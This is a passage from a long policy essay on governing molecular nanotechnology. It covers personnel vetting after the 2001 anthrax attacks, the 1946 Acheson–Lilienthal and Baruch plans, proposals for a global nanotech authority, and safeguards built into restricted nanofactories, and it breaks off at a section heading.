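Part of that evidence was genetic. According to the official summary, which Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010) quotes, investigators traced the spores to a single batch that Ivins had created and maintained. But a National Academies committee that reviewed the science for the FBI concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The critical blog emptywheel reproduces some of its reasons. Ivins's flask was not the immediate source of the spores in the letters, so if they did descend from it, somebody must have grown and purified a new batch. The material in the New York letters also differed physically from the material in the Washington letters.

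None of this clears Ivins, who knew how to grow and purify spores. The FBI also had other kinds of evidence, and the committee did not judge the case as a whole. But someone else with a sample could have been responsible. ProPublica's *Secret Reports With Security Spotty Many Had Access to Anthrax* describes Army reports of poor security before the attacks.

A panel of mostly psychiatrists carried out the main review of the vetting, after a federal judge authorised it to study Ivins's mental health records. It found that he already had a long history of mental illness when he started at the laboratory in 1980, and that this would have disqualified him from a security clearance if officials had known. They could easily have found out. CBS News reports that Ivins named his psychiatrist on disclosure forms, but that background investigators never interviewed her or looked at her records.

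Officials also missed later chances. An Army spokeswoman quoted by CBS News said the Army granted Ivins a clearance in September 2004, three years after the attacks, and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. He kept his access to the strain used in the letters until November 2007. He had presumably passed the FBI's records check by then, because the Federal Select Agent Program had been running since 2003. Lawfare reports that the panel believed only his involuntary commitment for psychiatric treatment had prevented a mass shooting.

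The panel's account warrants some caution. The panel had the advantage of hindsight, and its chairman had been an FBI consultant during the investigation, as Good Morning America's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Preventable* notes. It also made a fairly narrow claim, that the existing rules should have excluded Ivins. It did not claim that psychiatrists can pick out future attackers. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) reports that no member of the panel believed a bioterrorist profile exists.

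A supporter of vetting could fairly reply that nobody had really tried it, since one telephone call to the psychiatrist might have been enough. This is a better defence of the idea of vetting than of relying on it, because investigators who process thousands of ordinary people will sometimes skip the call. If Ivins was innocent, the record of vetting is hardly better, because the culprit may well have been another insider whom nobody has identified.

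A two-person rule might have done more. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Documents* include a chart of the hours Ivins spent in his laboratory at night. A partner in the room would have made it harder for him or anyone else to prepare the spores in secret, whatever their medical history.

The government has since tightened the rules for the most dangerous agents. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) requires laboratories that hold these agents to assess people before giving them access and to monitor them afterwards. This brings pathogen work closer to the nuclear model, but only for some of the listed agents.

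### How reliable would operators have to be?

Suppose that 10,000 people around the world may run an unrestricted assembler, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it in a given year. By the formula for at least one failure among many holders, the chance of misuse somewhere is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

a year. Over fifty years it is 39%. This is with operators of extraordinary reliability, any one of whom would have only a one-in-20,000 chance of misusing the machine during a fifty-year career.

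The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with dangerous pathogens, offers a rough test of whether real people are this reliable. It reports no illness or death among the general public from work in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003. At the end of 2024 it had 8,902 approved people. If 9,000 is typical, the record covers about 190,000 person-years without a known attack.

That is good evidence against attack rates much higher than one per 63,000 person-years, but the record is too short to distinguish that rate from one in a million. If the true rate were one in 63,000, we would expect three attacks in that time, and there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none (e^−3 ≈ 0.05). The difference between the two rates is large, since at one in 63,000 the chance of misuse among 10,000 assembler operators would be about 15% a year. To establish the one-in-a-million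 rate with the same confidence, the programme would need about three million person-years without an attack, which would take its present workforce more than 300 years.

Better tests of character would help, but they run into the problem of base rates: when very few people are dangerous, most of the people whom a test flags will be harmless. Let b be the share of operators who are dangerous, s the share of those whom the test catches, and f the share of honest people whom it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is

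sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Suppose one operator in 10,000 is dangerous, and a psychological test always catches that person but also flags 5% of honest people. Of 10,000 operators, it will flag the dangerous one and about 500 honest ones, so the chance that a flagged operator is dangerous is about 0.2%. For a flag to be right even half the time, the test could wrongly flag only about one honest person in 10,000, and no psychological test is nearly that accurate.

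This is less damaging than people sometimes suppose. An employer does not need the kind of proof a criminal court does, and losing 500 good applicants is worth it to keep out somebody who might kill millions. The larger difficulty is that people change, so the test has to be repeated. An honest operator who takes it every year has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once in twenty years, if the test's errors are independent. Staff who expect this will be tempted to hide their troubles and avoid doctors, which would deprive vetters of information they need. Managers who see hundreds of false alarms will be tempted to ignore the next one.

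### Whether power changes the people who hold it

Vetting also relies on the assumption that a trustworthy applicant will be a trustworthy operator. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) tested something like this assumption in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*. They had people play games for real money in which a leader decided how much everyone received. The leader could serve the group or take a larger payout that left the group as a whole with less. The researchers gave some leaders more power, through either more followers or more freedom to divide the money.

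In an experiment with 478 participants, both kinds of power made leaders more likely to abuse their position. Another experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time and measured their honesty and testosterone. Honest leaders abused their position less at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Abuse was most common among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone.

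Both experiments came from the same research group, and there is reason to be wary of the hormone result in particular. A well-known 2010 experiment with 42 people found that adopting a powerful pose raised testosterone, but Eva Ranehill and colleagues found no effect on testosterone when they repeated it with 200 people in 2015. There is also evidence that character matters more than Bendahan's group found. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported that power made people more selfish if being moral was not an important part of how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it was.

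Taking extra money in a game is very different from building a weapon, so these experiments provide little evidence about mass murder. They are more relevant to ordinary corruption, such as an operator doing an unauthorised favour for a friend or making a spare machine just in case. If power does encourage this kind of behaviour, screening operators when they are hired is not enough, and the case for continuous monitoring is stronger.

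Monitoring works only if supervisors can revoke access. A commander can end someone's access to nuclear weapons by removing them from duty, but an assembler operator who has already built a second unrestricted machine would still have it after losing access to the first.

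## The case for a single public authority

The simplest argument for a single public authority is that if it owned every assembler, an operator it dismissed would leave without a machine. This argument does not depend on finding unusually good people. Some operators will fail however carefully they are chosen. A company that stops to check a dangerous design may lose business to one that doesn't, and rival governments face the same pressure. An authority with no competitors would have less reason to hurry. It could also keep the number of machines low and treat any machine it did not own or license as a violation.

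The fullest plan for a single public authority dates from 1946 and concerned atomic energy. Later proposals for an authority over assemblers ran into most of the same problems.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world might control atomic energy. The committee recruited five consultants: Tennessee Valley Authority chairman David Lilienthal, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and three senior businessmen. After about seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

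The consultants first considered a treaty against atomic bombs, enforced by international inspectors, and unanimously rejected it. Mining uranium, refining it and making it fissionable look much the same whether the owner wants power or weapons, so inspectors at a lawful plant would have to work out what the owner intended. A single plant that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to be as well informed as the engineers they watched, and few people with that knowledge would want a career as inspectors. Each government would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

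So the consultants proposed to forbid the activity to everyone except an international Atomic Development Authority. A uranium mine run by anyone else would be a violation, and an inspector who found one would not need to establish its purpose.

The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, partly so that it would be the first to know if some new material became dangerous. Nations and companies would need licences to run small research reactors, make radioactive isotopes and eventually generate power. The Authority would lease them fuel in a "denatured" form that nobody could use in a bomb without difficult further processing. The consultants thought that a government that diverted the fuel from one of these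 power reactors might need two or three years to make a few weapons. They expected the Authority to keep control of about half of all atomic power.

Most inspection would happen during other work. Engineers who came to advise on a licensed reactor would also see how its owner was running it, and geologists surveying for ore would be well placed to spot an illegal mine. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body like the International Court, which could then ask the government concerned to open the site.

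The scheme depended on uranium. Barnard and colleagues wrote that if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, the problem of protection would be vastly more difficult. An assembler authority would face roughly that problem with carbon, which is also common. Inspectors would still not have to judge motives, because any unlicensed machine would be a violation, but they would have far more places to search.

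### What Baruch changed

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and nearly all its powers but added punishment. He listed five offences:

1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
2. possessing or separating material suitable for one
3. seizing a plant that the Authority owned or licensed
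4. wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
5. running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one

Baruch wanted governments to fix the penalties in advance and make them as immediate and certain as possible. Any of the five great powers could veto a penalty under the UN Charter, so he proposed that the veto should not protect anyone who broke this agreement. The Carnegie Endowment notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Their report relied on the Authority to give other states a clear warning early enough for them to act, alone or together, and left the choice of action to them.

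Baruch's reason was that a long debate would take too much time. He estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He also remarked that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. This was a problem for the consultants, whose case for letting nations run their own reactors depended heavily on denaturing.

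The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the system of control was working.

### Why the plan failed

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled home that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy stocks. The Americans would not give up their bombs before controls were in place. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, the United States was demobilising quickly and feared the Soviet troops in Europe. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto and saw the American plan as a way to preserve the US monopoly.

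The Commission voted at the end of December. Ten members supported the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Despite this majority, the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council.

The Soviet archives suggest that agreement on the Baruch Plan was never close. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents, obtained by the historian Sergey Radchenko, which show that Stalin followed the negotiations carefully. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, run through the Security Council, where he had a veto. But he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up.

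Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the two powers had conflicting interests around the world, and the American government itself had lost hope by mid-1946. If they are right, a softer line on the veto would probably not have saved the plan. They also caution that this is a single case, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome.

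Timing mattered as much as institutions in the 1946 negotiations over atomic weapons. The United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union was working hard to get it, and each wanted the other to take the first risk. No government yet has an assembler to hand over, which favours an early agreement. But the governments of 1946 had just seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a future technology may not give such a visible warning before governments have to act.

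### Gubrud's argument from unstable rivalry

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that rival states with assemblers could not keep the peace as nuclear powers had. A nuclear power that already has enough missiles to destroy its enemy gains little by building more. But assemblers would copy themselves so fast that the side that started building first could soon have many times as many weapons as the other.

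Suppose that a country's factories double in number every T hours, and that its equally capable rival starts d hours later. While the doubling lasts, the first country's advantage is

2^(d/T)

Gubrud suggests that the basic machines might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. A rival who hesitated for an hour would then be outnumbered 16 to 1. Each government would know this and be afraid to wait.

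How much a head start matters depends on how long the doubling lasts. Suppose again that factories need 100 megajoules each to build and copy themselves every hour, and that each government can supply them with 100 gigawatts, roughly Japan's average electricity use. That is enough for 3.6 million new factories an hour, so the doubling stops after about 22 hours. A rival who started an hour late then has half as many factories. Ten hours later, with both sides adding 3.6 million an hour, the rival is only about 9% behind. The pressure to go first would be extreme for about a day and would then ease, unless the leader had already attacked.

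Gubrud also expected the race to end badly even between equals. Both sides would fill the oceans and nearby space with small, intermingled weapons. The more weapons there were, the closer the nearest enemy weapon would be, and the less time either side would have to react to an attack. A coordinated first strike could destroy much of the other side's force before the order to hit back arrived, since the order could travel no faster than light.

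Gubrud concluded that the world would eventually need an "integrated international security system", in effect a single global regime. It would fall short of an authority that owns the machines. States would agree not to stockpile weapons or prepare the plants to mass-produce them, and would let their treaty partners monitor their territory. He thought the partners could verify compliance because a large build-up is hard to hide. But a finished arsenal is harder to hide than the handful of factories that could produce one within a day or two, and monitors would most need to find those factories. Gubrud expected a weak regime to collapse in a serious crisis, so he wanted states to build a strong one while they were still at peace.

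### Guardian, Commercial and Information organisations

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology also wanted a global administration, but its research director doubted that any one kind of institution could run it. *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology* (Phoenix, 2002) develops an idea from the writer Jane Jacobs and divides organisations into three types by the rules they follow.

Guardian organisations, such as armies and police forces, exist to prevent losses. They may use force and secrecy, and they avoid trade because a guard who does business with outsiders is easier to bribe. If nanofactories existed, these organisations would search for people making weapons and deal quickly with anything dangerous that escaped.

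Commercial organisations trade, so they need to be honest and efficient. They would pay for much of the development and turn inventions into products people want to use. Information organisations handle goods that anyone can copy for almost nothing, and try to spread them as widely as possible. Phoenix's example is the volunteers who write the free operating system Linux. Once a nanofactory can make a product from a file, similar volunteers could design water filters or medical devices and give the designs away.

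Phoenix thought each type would fail if it governed alone. Guardians would restrict the machines so tightly that people would turn to a black market, and no one could stop the smuggling of self-replicating machines. Companies would ignore hidden costs and anyone who could not pay. Fear of lawsuits might keep their designs safe for a while, until somebody exploited a flaw. Information groups want to publish everything and dislike authority, so they would be bad at keeping a weapon design secret or stopping the person who used it. He wanted all three to work through a shared network of restricted nanofactories that would not make certain products.

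In the Foresight Institute's *Administering Nanotechnology*, Phoenix described a structure he had worked on with Robert Chappell, an "interlateral organization" with one branch of each type. Each branch would reach its own answer to a policy question, and the three would then negotiate a compromise. The Guardian branch would include all the major industrial nations, and the Commercial branch might resemble a large consortium. Scientists and ethicists would advise but not decide. The organisation would inspect military programmes, watch for independent assembler projects, and certify both products and the people who develop them.

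The compromise is the weak point, because Phoenix does not explain what happens if the Guardians refuse to release a design and the other two branches insist. He also argued in his 2002 paper that a problem needing several codes of ethics needs several organisations, and that even separate branches within one organisation would be hard to maintain. This argument counts against his own design, and more heavily against an Atomic Development Authority that mines, sells, researches and polices.

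### IntelRep

Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and satellite entrepreneur, made the proposal closest to the 1946 model. In a 2005 lecture she suggested a treaty body called IntelRep, the International Self-Replicating Technology Organization, with exclusive worldwide rights to produce self-replicating machines. She said most people wanted to ban the machines, but she thought it better to let one organisation develop them.

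Rothblatt modelled IntelRep on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly owned communications satellites. Every country could join, and each would receive a nominal share on signing and could buy more. Rothblatt imagined the United States taking 20–30%. A country could appoint a private company to represent it. IntelRep would run competing laboratories in Asia, the Americas and a combined Europe and Africa region, and would fund itself by selling products to its members, who would resell them.

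In return, members would enforce IntelRep's monopoly at home, prosecute anyone who tried to build replicators independently, and let IntelRep monitor companies on their territory that worked on molecular nanotechnology. They would also screen potential customers for responsibility and signs of misuse. IntelRep would therefore make the machines, but each government would decide which of its own citizens could buy their products, and a careless or corrupt government might approve almost anyone.

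IntelRep could go further than the Foresight Institute's guidelines and release replicators into the open environment, for instance to limit the damage from a natural disaster. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, responding in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (2006), liked the proposal because he believed a defence against hostile replicators would eventually have to replicate too, and he wanted responsible people in charge of it.

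### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who votes | Who inspects | Who may buy | A state that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority | A UN body oversees it; under Baruch, no veto protects violators | The Authority's own engineers and geologists | Nations and firms, which lease fuel under licence | No special rule, but a dangerous plant outside the system serves as an alarm |
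| Gubrud's security system | States, by mutual agreement | Treaty partners monitor one another | Not specified | Not specified; others would probably rearm |
| Three-branch administration | Each branch decides, then all three compromise | The organisation, including inside military programmes | The whole population, with limits on what the machines make | No penalty; each group has to see joining as in its interest |
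| IntelRep | Not specified; ownership follows shares | IntelRep monitors firms and members prosecute | Customers whom member governments have screened | Gets no share of the profits, training or products |

The last column is the weakest in every case. Rothblatt expected every other country to follow right away once the United States, Britain and China signed. That is believable for most countries, since they would get a free share in something they could not build themselves. A country that could build its own replicators would be giving up much more. If worldwide rights were worth $100 billion, her illustrative figure, a 5% share would be worth $5 billion, and a government might well value an independent arsenal at more than that. IntelRep's rewards would therefore appeal most to harmless states.

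### Slowness, capture and sovereignty

International bodies take years to set up and often months to decide anything. Mike Treder, director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, accepted this in *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003). He thought creating the administration might take as long as twenty years, and concluded that work should start at once. More than twenty years later, neither the administration nor the machines exist.

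A slow response to a violation is a separate problem. Baruch proposed settling the penalties beforehand and removing the veto. Phoenix partly defended slowness, because guardians who change their methods too quickly may adopt ones that do more harm than the problem they are meant to solve. He wanted other organisations to innovate and the guardians to adopt what worked. These answers are reasonable if a violation takes a year to carry out, as Baruch assumed, but if it takes a day, only a nearly automatic response would be fast enough. Few governments would agree to let a treaty start a war automatically.

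Somebody might also capture the authority. The 1946 consultants worried mainly about the governments on whose land its plants would stand. They did not think guards could hold a plant against its host country, so they proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world. If a government seized the ones on its land, its rivals would have comparable ones on theirs. This works less well with machines that copy themselves. If the factories doubled every hour and the other governments took six hours to react, the first government would have 64 times what it had seized before the others began. Spreading the machines out would also give more governments the chance to seize some.

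Capture by commercial interests is slower and harder to see. Rothblatt regarded the profit motive as an advantage because it would keep IntelRep's managers from becoming timid bureaucrats, and she expected its member countries to restrain it. But IntelRep would both sell replicators' products and judge whether the replicators were safe. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role, promoting and regulating nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 after critics complained that promotion had weakened regulation. Intelsat is not an encouraging model either, because it had become a private company in 2001, four years before Rothblatt's lecture. Staff might also abuse the authority's power for political ends. Lewis quotes Drexler's fear that governments would use systems built to suppress terrorism to suppress much else.

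The most damaging objection in 1946 concerned sovereignty. According to Time's *International: Faces to the Sun* (1946), delegates applauded Baruch's speech but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Their doubt was reasonable, because no vote can make a great power submit to punishment. The terms that the Commission discussed in December, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, partly reflected this. Under those terms, a grave violation might give other states the right of self-defence, which meant they could go to war.

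Gubrud replied that states could share a system of security and still make their own laws about everything else. The 1946 consultants similarly proposed giving the Authority only the dangerous work and leaving the rest in national hands. Rothblatt relied on consent, reasoning that a country accepts the risks when it signs the treaty. Her principles require the consent of everyone who might be affected, yet she wanted the treaty to take effect after a few countries had signed. A replicator released in the open could then cross into a country that had never signed.

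Governments eventually settled for the more modest International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which mostly checks nuclear programmes that states own and run themselves. The consultants had thought a similar arrangement hopeless. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, which is too many to call the agency a success but far fewer than could have built them. The blogger Signore Galilei (2026), in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes*, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The record on nuclear weapons seems to support this. But the agency's inspectors can measure a country's uranium and plutonium and ask where any missing material went, which inspectors of nanofactories could not do with carbon.

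## The case for limits built into the machine

Inspectors would have much less to look for if the nanofactories people owned could make only safe things. Even a careless, greedy or murderous owner could do little more harm with one than with a microwave oven. Nobody would have to vet owners or keep the machines scarce, which makes built-in limits attractive to people who want the technology to reach everyone.

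### Limited assemblers and sealed laboratories

Drexler's version, from *Engines of Creation*, has two parts. Most people would use limited assemblers, which can make only what they are programmed to make and cannot copy themselves without limit. Inventors would use sealed assembler laboratories, containers where anyone may build anything but only information can leave. Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit later described both in a book that the Foresight Institute has put online.

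The laboratory relies on a difference in scale. A cubic micron has room for millions of molecular components, so a few cubic microns would make a spacious workshop. A wall one centimetre thick is 10,000 times as thick as a device one micron across, which is like a person facing a wall nearly 20 kilometres thick. A spark of static electricity could incinerate anything inside that looked dangerous. The book imagines a developer in Texas remotely running experiments in a laboratory in Maine, which would guard its clients' secrets and answer to regulators if anything but information got out.

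A new device would pass from the laboratory to the public roughly as follows:

1. The inventor builds and tests it inside a sealed laboratory, without asking anyone's permission.
2. The design and the test results leave as data. Critics can build the same device in sealed laboratories of their own and look for faults.
3. Regulators inspect the device, which until then counts as experimental.
4. If they approve it, manufacturers program limited assemblers to make it. It can then be cheap and abundant, and the main cost might be the designer's royalty.

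Most licensing systems require a researcher to get permission before starting, but this one requires it only when there is a working device to judge. Drexler and his co-authors thought this would also help the police, because nobody would have an innocent reason to build experimental devices outside a sealed laboratory.

Sealed laboratories can still let out dangerous information. Someone could secretly perfect a weapon in one and take the design away as easily as the design for a water filter. The design would be useless as long as every machine outside was limited. But a single unrestricted assembler could build weapons from a whole collection of tested designs, so sealed laboratories are safe only if the limited assemblers are secure.

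The book also quotes Ralph Merkle, who wanted special regulation for systems that copy themselves but thought that devices that cannot do so "pose no extraordinary problems". This seems too relaxed, because a factory that turned out a million cheap drones would be an extraordinary problem even though the drones could not copy themselves. Limited assemblers would prevent this only if whoever approves their products excludes such drones.

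### Copy counters and artificial vitamins

Limited assemblers need some mechanism to enforce their limits. An obvious one is a counter that stops a machine from copying itself too often. But limiting the number of copies each machine makes is not enough. If each machine may make two copies and must then stop, each generation is still twice as large as the last. The counter therefore has to limit the number of generations too. Each copy starts with a count one lower than its parent's, and a machine at zero makes no copies. If the original starts at ten and each machine may make two copies, growth stops at 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 machines.

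This limit works only while the counter is copied correctly. If an error disables it in one of the 2,047 machines, that machine's descendants inherit the fault, keep multiplying, and soon outnumber all the others. To prevent this, the Foresight Guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, say that a replicator carrying its own blueprint should store it in encrypted form, so that any copying error turns it into nonsense. A small error that might have removed only the counter from a plain blueprint then leaves a machine that cannot build anything. The Guidelines also suggest giving machines termination dates and making replicating systems keep an audit trail.

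Another limit is to make the machine depend on something it cannot find in nature. Freitas and Merkle use the word "vitamin" for a part that a replicator needs but cannot make. They describe therapeutic gut bacteria that genetic engineers altered by removing the gene for making thymidine, a building block of DNA. The bacteria live in the gut, where thymidine is available, and die within 72 hours outside it. An artificial vitamin could set a stricter limit, since it need not exist anywhere outside a supplier's warehouse. By one count, an assembler that builds with hydrocarbons might need only two inputs, acetylene and one vitamin. Welders buy acetylene by the cylinder, so control over such a machine would depend entirely on controlling the supply of the vitamin.

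A truly universal assembler would undermine this safeguard. If a machine can build almost any stable structure, it can probably make the vitamin it depends on, or build a second machine that makes it. The designer therefore has to restrict what the machine can build so that it can't produce the vitamin. Limited assemblers in general give up some capability for safety in the same way.

### The broadcast architecture

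Merkle's main contribution was a way to keep the instructions out of the machine. Living things, von Neumann's replicator and Drexler's 1986 assembler each carry a full set of plans. Freitas and Merkle point out that this is unnecessary. A 1980 NASA study had noted that people on Earth could supply the instructions for a self-replicating factory on the Moon, and Drexler applied the idea to molecular machines in *Nanosystems*.

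Merkle's first design of 1992 had an onboard computer and a pressure sensor to pick up instructions sent through the surrounding liquid. By the end of that year, according to Freitas and Merkle, he had removed the computer. In the resulting broadcast architecture, one large computer works out simple instructions and sends them to many constructors at once. Merkle called these constructors "gutless wonders", barely able to interpret an order to move an arm one nanometre to the left. They store no plans, so they stop when the signal stops. This design also makes them smaller and simpler, and an operator can switch them all to a new product by changing the broadcast.

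Living cells also work from broadcast instructions. The nucleus sends out messenger RNA, and up to ten million ribosomes follow it to make proteins. But a cell carries its nucleus with it, so it can multiply by itself. Safety therefore depends on keeping the broadcasting computer somewhere the constructors cannot take it, ideally in a large box with a person beside it.

Designers can make a replicator depend on both broadcast control signals and "vitamins", which are parts it needs but cannot make. In Zyvex's scheme for exponential assembly, tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, doubling their number until they fill both surfaces. Freitas and Merkle regard the system as very safe because the arms depend on outside control signals and power, and on parts that only a lithography plant can make.

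The broadcast architecture protects against runaway machines much better than it protects against people. Whoever controls the transmitter controls every constructor, and a thief could steal some constructors and build a transmitter. Jacobstein suggests encrypting the instructions, but a constructor that can barely move its arm on command cannot hold the key and decode the message. Engineers would have to put the decoder in the wall of the vessel or the casing of the factory, and a thief who got past it could control the constructors inside with unencrypted instructions.

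### Accidents and attackers

Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if its design prevents it from surviving mutation or evolving, and it does not compete with living things for resources. They argue that their own assembler would meet the last condition because it would get its carbon from simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene or butane. They also think designers could make a malfunction as unlikely as they liked by adding safeguards.

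For accidents this is reasonable. If three safeguards each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same year is

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

or one in a billion. An attacker does not have to wait for a coincidence, though. He can defeat one safeguard, study the next, and take as long as he needs. Jacobstein, who also describes layered designs as "arbitrarily safe", concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most embedded controls.

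The title of Drexler and Phoenix's 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, refers to production systems that rapidly increase their own capacity. In 1986 Drexler expected small replicating assemblers to do this, and thought them harmless because sensible designs would need specially prepared materials. The desktop factories he later preferred could also grow exponentially. He wrote in a 2006 letter that one weighing 10 kilograms could make its own weight in products within hours.

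Such factories make accidental grey goo very unlikely, but they would still build a missile if the operator sent the right file. In a passage Freitas quotes, Phoenix and Drexler themselves treated weapons as the greater concern and left the problem to arms control.

### The restricted nanofactory

*Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) had already proposed restricting the operator as well. It first separated control of factories from control of products. A car made in a nanofactory could not turn into grey goo any more than a steel car could, and bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration already know how to judge ordinary products. A factory is different because it could make weapons or more factories. If it could make only approved products, people could safely keep one at home.

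Their factory would be about the size of a microwave oven, with its fabricators fixed inside and a single interface for all orders. In the simplest version, the maker would store a few safe designs in the factory and provide no way to add more. Phoenix and Treder considered this fairly reliable but not very useful, and worried that someone might open the factory and rewrite the list. They preferred a factory connected to a central controller. Someone who wanted, say, a bicycle would get it like this:

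1. The owner chooses a design from a central library. The library has given each design a cryptographic signature, and may have attached conditions. Some designs might require payment, and only a doctor could order certain medical tools.
2. The factory requests permission from the central controller for this particular job.
3. The factory checks the signature. If the design did not come from the library, the signature will be missing or wrong, and the factory will not build it.
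4. The factory builds the bicycle and reports its status to the controller.

In the strictest version the factory would have to stay connected all the time, and would permanently disable itself if the connection broke.

In the usual form of digital signature, the library computes the signature from the design with a secret key, and the factory checks it with a different, public key. Changing a single instruction in the design makes the signature invalid. The public key can check signatures but cannot create them, so a thief who took a factory apart would not find the key needed to sign his own design.

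The permanent connection would have other uses. A factory could report tampering as it happened, and Phoenix and Treder expected the police to arrest anyone whose attempt failed. If engineers found a flaw in one model, the controller could shut down every factory of that model. The controller could also track each factory's location, so a country could forbid certain products on its own territory.

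Phoenix and Treder would leave room for invention within these limits by having designers work with ready-made blocks instead of specifying every atom. Each block would be about 1,000 atoms along each side, or a billion atoms in all, which is several times smaller than a bacterium but large enough to hold a tiny motor or a computer. They thought the blocks would be too big for the molecular work inside a fabricator. As long as no block contained machinery for positioning reactive molecules, designers could combine them in any way without producing a new kind of nanofactory. Children could invent robots with a simple kit. Adults would need an engineering certificate to design more powerful products, but they would have to prove only their competence, because even a malicious engineer could not use the blocks to make a fabricator. Software would check most designs for stored energy, strength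 and computing power, and people would examine the rest.

A restricted factory could also be approved to make copies of itself, so its owner could make one for a neighbour with the same restrictions. Phoenix and Treder wanted the factories to spread because they expected scarcity to create a black market and encourage others to develop their own. They warned that once one group had succeeded, a second project would be much easier and much more dangerous.

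Some of these features conflict. The paper lists emergency aid among the main benefits, but earthquakes and floods often cut communications, and under the strictest rule, losing contact would permanently disable every factory in the area. A grace period would solve this problem, but it would also give thieves that long to work undisturbed.

The size of the blocks is also less of a barrier than it seems. A scanning tunnelling microscope is vastly larger than a block, yet researchers at IBM used one to move single atoms in 1989. If someone could build millions of these microscopes from approved blocks, it might not matter much that each one is slow. Phoenix and Treder partly address this, because they wanted close control, from the design stage onwards, over any product that can manipulate molecules. But block size is then not enough, and safety depends on a reviewer recognising what the product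 could do.

### One breach in 100 million factories

Phoenix and Treder believed that engineers could make these controls "virtually unbreakable". They also warned that anyone who found a way to build unapproved products could make an unrestricted factory and distribute copies of it. If they were right on both points, even controls that are very hard to break may not be enough.

Suppose there are 100 million restricted factories, which is far fewer than one per household worldwide, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of a breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is

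1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^100,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

a year, and about 63% over ten years. To reduce it to 0.1% a year, each factory's chance of a breach would have to be one in 100 billion.

A hundred unrestricted machines, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious failure, would carry the same 9.5% risk. The restrictions would therefore let a million times as many people have a factory at no extra risk. That is impressive, but a 9.5% risk is still too high, and Phoenix and Treder would let owners make as many more factories as they liked.

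The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because factories of the same model would share the same flaws. One person who found a flaw could exploit it in millions of machines, or publish it so that others could. It may be more realistic to estimate the chance that somebody finds a serious flaw in the design. If that chance is 1% a year, it comes to about 40% over fifty years, and the number of factories matters mainly because more owners means more people looking for flaws.

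Remote shutdown helps if the defenders find the flaw first. They would then have to switch off perhaps tens of millions of machines that people relied on, and would be under pressure to wait until they were certain. If an attacker found it first, shutdown would be of little use, because an unrestricted factory need not contain anything that responds to the controller. If each factory copied itself once an hour, one would become more than a thousand within ten hours.

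Phoenix and Treder argued that the necessary technology already existed, citing smart cards, digital mobile phones and the coming digital rights management systems to stop people from copying films and music. Digital rights management is an awkward example, since hobbyists had broken the copy protection on DVDs in 1999. The mathematics of digital signatures has proved much harder to break, and attackers more often bypass it, for instance by reading a secret out of a chip or disabling the part that checks signatures. Someone who could send signals directly to a nanofactory's fabricators would not need a signed design.

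A nanofactory might be much harder to open than a DVD player. Its makers could pack it with sensors as small as its working parts, and an intruder would have to get past them without setting off an alarm. Some DNA synthesizers and 3D printers already carry simpler checks, but nobody has yet had a nanofactory to try to break into. Arresting people who fail does not help when the attacker is a government, which could buy a thousand factories, ruin 999 of them and learn something from each.

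### Who approves the designs

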